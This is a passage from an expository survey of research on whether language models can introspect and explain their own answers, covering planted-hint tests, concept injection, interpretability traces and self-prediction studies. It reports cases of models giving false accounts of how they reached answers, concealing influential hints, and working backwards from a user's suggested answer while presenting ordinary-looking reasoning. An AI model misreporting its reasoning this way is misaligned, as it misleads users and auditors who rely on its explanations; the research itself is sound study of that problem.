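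In July 2026, Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested newer models than the other researchers had. The models had to match three short answers about happiness to the students who wrote them, who were aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 matched 94 per cent of the answers correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 63 per cent. Grok 4.5, the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 did no better than guessing, and usually gave the teenager's answer to one of the adults.

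Lee then revealed the true authors and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy, 23 per cent, and the highest average confidence, 88 per cent. It also blamed stereotyping by far the most often, using a form of that word in 68 of its 114 explanations, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't correspond to the quality of its judgement, and that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the model's answers.

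The first conclusion is sound, though it rests on only three short texts. The second needs more support. DeepSeek V4 may well have relied heavily on stereotypes, in which case its frequent statements that it did so would be true. But they are weak evidence of self-knowledge because they came after the reveal. Anyone who learns that a teenager wrote the formal answer, and sees that the model attributed it to an adult, can guess that a stereotype was to blame. GPT-4o made about as many mistakes as DeepSeek V4 but used the word "stereotype" in only 2 of 114 explanations, which suggests that the models differ in how they describe errors as well as in how they make them.

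### How the good and bad results fit together

Suppose the bank's model decides mainly on income and debt, but the applicant's name changes three decisions in a hundred. If the model always explains itself in terms of income and debt, the clerk can use its explanations to predict most of its other decisions. But a researcher who checks whether the explanations mention the name in the three decisions it changed will give the model a score of zero. Both findings would be correct, because the explanations describe the model's general criteria but miss the cause in particular cases.

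The planted-hint tests cover only cases where something irrelevant or improper changed the answer. Chua and Evans's hints usually left 70 to 90 per cent of answers unchanged, and the test excludes whatever the models said about those. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues averaged over pairs of cases that mostly differed in features relevant to the question, such as a patient's age or type of chest pain. The poor results on minimal changes are consistent with this pattern, because a model can know which features favour an answer without knowing exactly where its answer changes.

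A model that only looked for good reasons for its answers would produce much of this pattern. Its explanations would usually be right when good reasons determined its answer, and wrong when a name or a hint did. Other models would explain its answers almost as well as it did, just as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's study guessed what affected judgements of intelligence as accurately as the people who had made them. This account doesn't explain why a model's own explanations still do a few points better.

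Which result matters more depends on what the explanation is for. A clerk who wants to know what sort of applicant the model usually refuses can learn something from its explanations. But an auditor looking for prejudice can't rely on them, because they are most likely to leave out the cause of a decision when that cause is prejudice.

### What a mention or an omission leaves open

If a model's explanation leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, we can't tell from the omission whether the computation behind the explanation made no use of that influence or used it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh's experiment with an expert's opinion has the same limitation. Young's comparison of reasoning and answers suggests that a model can fail to mention a hint even when it has information about it, since a model that has just written about a hint in its reasoning can draw on that text when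 it writes its answer.

A mention of the hint is ambiguous too, because the model can still read the hint when it explains itself. A model could read that a professor favours B, see that it answered B although the evidence favours A, and infer that the professor's view influenced it. That explanation would be correct, but the model wouldn't have needed causal access to its computation to produce it. Better hints or stricter judges won't remove the ambiguity, because every test of this kind changes text that the model reads again when it explains itself. An experimenter has to leave the text unchanged and intervene on the model's activations instead.

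## Experiments that look inside the model while it explains itself

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They identified features in the model and worked out which ones influenced which others. A feature is a pattern of activation that responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers also asked the model how it had found the answer, to compare its description with the trace.

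### How Claude added 36 and 59

The model computed the sum along parallel paths. On one path, features for rough size combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. On another, features for final digits combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a total ending in 5. Together, these results gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no carrying in the trace.

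The researchers also checked that the final-digit features do add final digits. The same features were active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where it had to add 36 to a year ending in 9 to get the publication year. When they replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with features for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found another unusual method in three mid-sized models, which represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it.

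The Anthropic researchers attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to add by a separate process that keeps whatever works, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

The reply would have been excellent if someone had asked why the sum is 95, because anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is right. But the researchers asked how the model got the answer, and it described steps that, as far as the trace shows, it never took. Only one of them, that 6 and 9 give a final 5, resembles anything in the trace. People also leave out the mechanism when they explain themselves without mentioning neurons, but someone who says she carried the 1 usually did think of carrying it. The model's reply correctly justified the answer but gave a false account of how the model reached it. Any competent outsider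 would have said the same thing after looking at the sum, which is typical of a task-grounded explanation.

In another case, the trace revealed the influence of a hint. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked this out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, and suppressing the features involved made 0.8 less likely. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, the model calculated it and kept to the right result whatever the user suggested. Both written calculations looked like ordinary working. The researchers had a good idea of what to look for, however, and their method captures only part of a model's computation.

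### Concept injection

A trace can show that a description is wrong. To test whether a description depends on an internal state, Lindsey changed the state directly, with a technique called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the concept, $v = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}$.
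2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, add the vector to its activations at the same layer, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.
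4. Compare the replies with those from trials without an injection.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. These rules follow from four criteria for introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the experiment addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | The model has to name the concept that Lindsey injected |
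| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | The text stays the same while the injection varies |
| Internality | The influence doesn't run through what the model has already written | The model has to report the injection before it mentions the concept |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the state as one that it is in | An urge to write "bread" isn't enough to answer whether there is an injected thought |

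Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models from 2025, did best of the models tested. They succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the most effective strength and about two thirds of the way through the layers. None of Anthropic's publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without injection. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model might have reported a thought only because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, so Lindsey told it that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18 per cent of trials.

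In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. In another, with "amphitheaters", the model began to deny the injection, wrote the word out of place, and only then reported an injected thought. That report was true, but anyone reading the reply could have inferred it from the misplaced word. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

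Even the successful reports contain much that Lindsey could not verify. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as overly intense and unnaturally prominent, and in other replies it described emotional reactions. The experiment confirms only that a concept was injected and which one it was. The model may have made up the rest to suit the question. A single reply can therefore combine a grounded report with confabulation that reads just like it.

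### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lindsey's 20 per cent counts only trials in which the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied the two abilities separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies at the best layer for detection, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9 per cent at any layer.

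About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common things. If the models had been dimly aware of the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, but Lederman and Mahowald found no such connection.

The researchers also changed Qwen's ability to name the injected concept more than its ability to detect the injection. In the original set-up, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". When the researchers replaced this with the concept itself, such as "Bread", Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection just before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but Qwen named the right concept much less often after injections in the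 middle and later layers. The timing also fits this pattern, as wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have an internal signal that something is unusual, but that it carries little information about what the unusual thing is. When a model later names it correctly, this is because the continuing injection makes the model more likely to write that word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people explain their own responses by guessing at plausible causes.

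The evidence for detection is weaker than the headline rates suggest. At one injection layer and strength, Qwen claimed in 29 per cent of replies to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so its reports seem to reflect more than a tendency to agree. But at many layers it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the remaining difference between these two rates as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this when they found that a longer prompt about Qwen itself lowered its rate of reports to roughly the rate for another model.

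Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that a model's answers can carry some information about an injected concept. They removed the injection before asking about it and measured how much the model's answer revealed about which of nine concepts they had used. The answers carried 1.05 bits of information with a prompt that encouraged introspection and 0.61 bits without that prompt. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would carry $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an earlier injection can leave traces that make a word more likely without the model recognising anything. They may be right, but such a report would still depend on the internal state while the visible text stayed fixed, so it would have causal access, though of the blind kind that Lindsey illustrates with the word "love".

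The content of an explanation matters most. Suppose the bank's model detected that something unusual had affected its loan decision but had no information about what it was. It would then guess a likely cause, and for a refused loan the most likely guess is the applicant's income.

### How detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, detects an injected concept. They found a group of features, which they call gates, that favour the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injected concept activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. These suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

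To test this, the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1 per cent of them. Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on the model's ability to name the concept. In runs where the researchers had already written the beginning of a "Yes" answer for the model, resetting the gates lowered the naming rate from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

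This helps explain why a model can notice an injection without identifying it. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and different concepts activate different ones, but the carriers act on the same few gates. A suppressed gate therefore indicates that something is there but not what it is. Naming the concept relies mostly on other components in later layers.

The ability to detect injected thoughts comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. The researchers also followed another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through each stage of its training. It didn't learn to tell when a thought had been injected by imitating good responses. It began to do so only after developers trained it on pairs of responses, one better than the other.

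Later training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction responsible for refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate in one setting rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while its false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts and the habit carries over to this task. Low detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how much a model could report about its own state.

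### Is noticing an anomaly introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can detect injections and ask what this ability involves. In Lindsey's design, a model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so a model that notices only that something is unusual will appear to notice the alteration.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi, and wanted to relate everything to it. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had, they detected real injections and rarely reported one on ordinary trials, much as Claude had done. But they frequently classified gaslight trials as injections.

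That alone isn't very damaging, since the models had no better label for what the prompt had done. So the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed, though it had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with only two choices. The Claude models that Lindsey studied might do better, but the researchers couldn't test them.

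Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for, and the model must represent those states as its own. Injection experiments meet the first condition by design, but the second is harder to establish. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large would detect many injections without representing anything about itself. A system could also monitor its own thoughts without being able to identify their source, so failing to tell an injection from a suggestive prompt doesn't prove that a model isn't monitoring its thoughts. The researchers grant this, and conclude only that success in the original test isn't evidence of monitoring.

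The gates in Gemma don't settle the question. Macar and colleagues show that detection is more than a general push towards "Yes". In 23.3 per cent of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested, the model reported an injection both when they moved its activations from one concept towards the other and when they moved them in the opposite direction. A single "yes" direction couldn't produce both reports. But features that respond to departures from normal and switch off a default "No" could still be a sophisticated version of the program that prints a warning.

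Other evidence for introspection fails even the first condition. In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical, each with a label computed from the model's own activations. After enough examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, and the classifier predicted one set of these labels at least as well as the model did. They made another set of labels arbitrary, so that the labels no longer matched anything in the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would get by always choosing the more common label.

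They found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false information, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and asked them to report on a three-level scale how strongly their activations favoured each answer. Gemma 3 27B reported the strength of the true answer correctly 48 per cent of the time. A classifier that was given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 57 per cent of the time. These results show that a model could have passed the original tests without any access to its activations. They don't show that models lack such access, since a model might have access to meaningful states and not to arbitrary ones.

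### Theories that don't need an inner monitor

Singh and colleagues criticize theories on which a mind knows its own states by representing them, through an inner sense or through thoughts about its thoughts. They explicitly exclude Carruthers's self-interpretation theory and Byrne's version of the transparency method from this criticism. Neither theory involves a mechanism that inspects internal states directly, so the absence of such a mechanism would not refute them.

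On Byrne's account, Ines has to have a belief to infer that she has it, but she doesn't have to detect it first. A model could do something similar if its assessment of the applicant's income led it both to refuse the loan and to cite the income afterwards. It might do this reliably and still be very bad at noticing injected concepts. People might well fail the test with three answers too. Someone who can't stop thinking about sushi may be unable to tell whether the thought came from a scientist stimulating her brain or from walking past a restaurant.

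On self-interpretation theories too, a bare signal that something is unusual could give a model the same kind of evidence as Katherine's feelings in Lawlor's example, though it would be poor evidence, and "apple" would be a bad inference from it. The results on labels matter more for these theories, because if a model can do a task from the input alone, its success is no reason to credit it with private evidence like Katherine's.

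A model might therefore know its reasons without having an inner monitor, or detect every injection without knowing its reasons. Keeling's claim that people's actual reasons tend to come to mind first suggests that it is more relevant to ask whether what drove a model's answer also drives its explanation. In 2026, researchers proposed two ways to test this.

### Do the decision and the report share a cause?

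Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One of them was Gregor Samsa, who had to choose between washing machines. Each product had five attributes, such as noise and price, and each character had a hidden set of random weights $p_1, \dots, p_5$. The right choice was the product with the higher value of

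$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the value of an attribute and the fraction puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The model learned only from examples of right choices and never saw the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state how heavily it weighted each attribute. Because the weights were random, it couldn't find the answer by considering what makes a good washing machine.

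The model learned to choose by the hidden weights long before it could report the weights it was using. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden ones, but its stated weights correlated at only about 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

Between these two points, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this information has to be available early enough for the model's existing machinery for describing things to use it. They tested this on a smaller, 40-layer model that had never learned to report accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

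They then looked for a sign of accurate reporting that doesn't require anyone to read the reports. They took the early and late versions of the large model and trained a small add-on for each, which taught it the preferences of one new character. They did this for 32 characters. For every part of an add-on, they estimated how much it contributed to the model's choices and how much to its reports. If $d$ and $r$ are the resulting lists of scores, the similarity between them is

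$$\frac{d \cdot r}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the scores are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. In the inaccurate models, the parts that mattered most for choosing were 11 layers later than those that mattered most for reporting. In the accurate models, both were in the same layer.

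The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how well the model did on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the add-on's effect. This is good evidence that the same stored information guides both the choice and the report in these models.

It doesn't show that the model monitors its decisions. The model may have learned what Gregor Samsa likes and use that both to choose for him and to describe his preferences. On a transparency theory, however, this is roughly how self-knowledge should work. A more serious limit is that the reports concern standing preferences, whereas the clerk wants to know what tipped one decision. In the comparison, every accurate model was also built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so some of the difference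 in similarity might come from other changes between the two versions.

The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues point out that a model with accurate reports and low similarity might be a "correct confabulator". A model that always gives low income as its reason and is usually right would fit that description.

### What would show that an explanation uses the cause of the answer

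Eftekharizadeh addresses the single decision. The experiment with the expert's opinion left open whether the computation behind the explanations used that opinion without the explanations mentioning it. Researchers usually cite three kinds of finding as evidence that a computation uses a piece of information, and Eftekharizadeh argues that each could arise even if the computation doesn't use it.

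| Finding | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Those components matter for writing any text | See whether equally important components of the same kind, in the same layer, do as well |
| Activations copied from the decision change the explanation | Any foreign activations would disturb it | Copy activations from a run with a different cue, or with neutral text |
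| A direction in the activations predicts which option the expert favoured | The information is present but unused | Edit along a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels |

In each case, the evidence is the difference between the real intervention and its control,

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

where $\Delta$ is the effect on the explanation, $I_C$ the intervention that targets the expert's choice, and $I_0$ one that matches it as closely as possible but carries no information about that choice. In the loan case, researchers might find a direction that represents the applicant's name, edit it while the model explains its refusal, and see the explanation change. They would still have to show that an equally large edit with no connection to the name changes it less.

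In one model, a direction predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.95$), and interventions on it had the largest effect in the study. This effect was clearly greater than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a control direction fitted to shuffled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect, so most of it had nothing to do with which option the expert favoured. In the other two models of the main analysis, the effect was negligible or absent.

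A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh reports two other possible explanations for the pass. The real and control interventions had altered the model's activations by different amounts. Changing the expert's choice had also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, and the model may have responded only to the agreement. The other models' failures don't show that their explanations ignored the expert, because the information could have reached those explanations by a route that none of the interventions touched.

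## Whether a model knows anything about itself that an outside observer does not

Researchers can test whether a model has an advantage in describing itself by comparing its statements with those of an outsider who has the same evidence and similar abilities. They don't need to examine the model's internal computation. If the model is more accurate, it has probably used something the outsider lacks. Philosophers call this kind of advantage privileged access. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same test to people when they compared readers of a job application with observers who hadn't seen it. For a language model, the outsider is usually another language model, and researchers can control what it learns about the first.

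### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, they had it complete the sentence. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

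Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained them:

1. Train a model, M1, on 30,000 examples of such questions with correct answers about its own behaviour.
2. Train a different model, M2, on the same number of examples about M1's behaviour.
3. Ask both models new questions about M1, from datasets that neither saw in training.

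If M1 had only learned patterns from the examples, M2 should have learned them too. But M1 did better.

| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

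Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training on questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so it had not just memorised facts about its earlier self.

The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. In the "Fuji" example, some layers would compute the word the model would write, and later layers would pick out its second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict anything about long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a story in a single pass.

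Self-simulation reveals what a model would do, not why. It could still help identify reasons, because if a bank's model could simulate its decision with the applicant's name changed, the result would show whether the name affected the decision. But in the closest test that Binder and colleagues ran, models had no advantage in predicting whether their own answers would change under pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

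### What the outsider is allowed to do

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This definition doesn't require a model to describe itself better than an outside observer could.

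Comșa and Shanahan give two examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't read aloud, and they conclude that it was most likely imitating human writers. They also asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a low setting, the model noted that its recent responses had been consistent and not very creative, and correctly estimated that the temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature influenced the estimate through its effect on the text. They point out that this fits theories on which people understand themselves in much the same way as they understand others.

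Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too easy. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly says that he has a fever. A causal process links the fever to his report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses equal or less computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Without the limit on computation, no model could qualify, since an outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could work out everything about it.

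They also repeated the temperature test with two GPT and two Gemini models. The models wrote factual sentences, crazy sentences or sentences of no specified type about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Other models judging the same sentences did no worse than the model that had written them, and no model did better than chance.

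Temperature is an odd subject for introspection because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores, so no activation represents it directly. A model might still detect that the software kept picking tokens the model had given low probabilities, which would be harder for an outsider. These models showed no sign of doing so.

Taken literally, Song and colleagues' definition also excludes the successes in *Looking Inward*, although they cite these as evidence of privileged access. Anyone can find out how Llama would complete a sentence by asking it to complete the sentence, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is far more reliable. Binder and colleagues themselves say this is why their tasks have no practical application. Reasons are a more promising case. To find out which of twenty details decided a loan application, a clerk might have to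 resubmit it many times. A model that could tell her in one reply would have a real advantage.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, designed a task that gives an outside observer almost no information. They adapted it from experiments in which people learn to change their own brain activity by trying to enlarge a circle on a screen, without knowing what controls its size. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score computed from its activations, for example from how positive the sentence appeared in them. The model had to raise the score without knowing what the score measured. A reader of the transcript would see only the repeated sentence and a series of numbers.

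Four Llama and Qwen models showed no reliable control over their own activations. With emotionally neutral sentences, the activations drifted towards "positive" whether the researchers rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or gave random scores. Some other settings had significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. Li Ji-An and colleagues had earlier reported that models could control their activations, but their models wrote new sentences and could have succeeded just by writing about kind actions. But the new result is about control, and a model might know about a state it can't change, as people can feel their hearts racing without being able to slow them.

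### Outsiders that are almost the same model

A model might predict itself well only because it resembles itself. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so if each assumes that other models are like it, each will predict itself best. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with similar ones. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their initial random seed.

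They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, of which only one was grammatical. A model's direct preference between them is the difference between the log probabilities that it gives to the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

The researchers also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other, $\Delta_{\text{stated}}$. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match a near twin's. The test depends on sentences where the twins differ, because a model can't predict its own preferences there from general knowledge of similar models.

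They found no such advantage. Even within a single model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Stated preferences matched the direct preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but being the same model added nothing beyond the effect of similarity. The result was the same when models were asked which of two words better continued a text, even if the text was nonsense or a random sequence of words.

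This is strong evidence that models don't answer questions about grammar by consulting their own probabilities. It is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model can properly answer it by thinking about English. The researchers didn't ask which sentence the model would be more likely to write. They also acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

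In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) did ask models about themselves, and found an advantage without any special training. In their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, a model has to predict a particular word of its own response, predict its choice in an ethical dilemma, work out which of several similar questions led to a response it gave, and guess a secret word from clues it wrote itself. Across the tasks, models did better with their own behaviour than other models did ($p = 0.021$). The comparison didn't control for how similar the models were, so a nearly identical model might have done just as well.

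The results on ethical dilemmas suggest how a model might predict itself without looking inward. Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 choose between two options after writing a chain of thought. When they asked it to predict this choice without a chain of thought, its predictions were closer to the choices it had made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. In Qwen3-32B, they found that attention in one layer spread more evenly over the description of the dilemma when the model predicted its choice. Copying this pattern into a run where the model answered immediately produced 23.9 per cent of the shift in its preference. They conjecture that the wider attention allows a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model predicts its choice by considering the dilemma more carefully, which is close to the transparency method.

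### Learning to report what training put there

Researchers can test whether a model is only guessing about itself by giving it tendencies that nobody would expect it to have. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models could then describe which tendency they had, with no examples in the prompt. Models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure. The training examples didn't include these descriptions. But Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the models may already have associated insecure code with statements about writing it, so that training on the code made the statements more likely.

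Reports of arbitrary numbers are harder to explain away. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Atkinson and colleagues later used with Gregor Samsa and his washing machines. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat, and then asked the models to report the hidden random weights behind the choices.

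| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the model before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after it learned to choose by them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The numbers are correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights their choices implied. For the last row, the researchers tested each model on characters whose weights it had not practised reporting. Practice also improved reports about preferences the models already had, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. For comparison, the highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

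These models didn't infer the weights from their own choices, as an outsider would have to. But their knowledge of the weights wasn't exclusive, because the researchers could estimate them from a statistical analysis of the choices. Plunkett and colleagues also take no position on whether the models introspected. Training a model to choose by certain weights may train it to report them as a side effect.

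### Learning to explain particular answers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained "explainer" models to report the results of experiments on a target model's internals. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model, given the same training. In one task, it received a feature from the target, as a list of numbers, and had to say what sort of text activates it. In another, it had to predict how the target's answer would change if researchers replaced some of the target's activations. In a third, it saw a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and had to say whether and how the target's answer would change without the hint.

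| Task | Target | Copy of the target | Close relative | Model from another family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 77.0 (Llama 3 8B) | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Predict the effect of replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | — | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | — | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The feature scores are ratings out of 100 of how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions. The other scores are percentages of predictions that were exactly right. Without training, Qwen3-8B got 8.9 per cent of the predictions about hints right. It predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, though about half of the answers did change. Its failure to mention hints was therefore not a permanent limitation.

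Li and colleagues take the copies' advantage as evidence of privileged access. For features, the close relative's score suggests that the advantage comes from similarity between the models. Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B as well as a copy did, presumably because both represent things in similar ways. The explainer also received the feature as an input, rather than having to find it in its own ongoing computation. The advantage on hints is larger and more relevant to reasons, but a close relative might do as well as a copy there too.

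A follow-up study addressed a problem with this kind of training. Learning to give explanations can change how a model answers, so explanations that were correct when training began may become false. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging its behaviour from changing. They minimised

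$$\text{error in explanations} + \lambda \times \text{change in behaviour},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training penalises change. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, and its explanations changed with it. Where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for questions with hints. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgements that could depend on whether a story was in the first person, and 63 per cent for refusals that could depend on the user's stated role. Nobody had trained it on explanations of the new behaviour.

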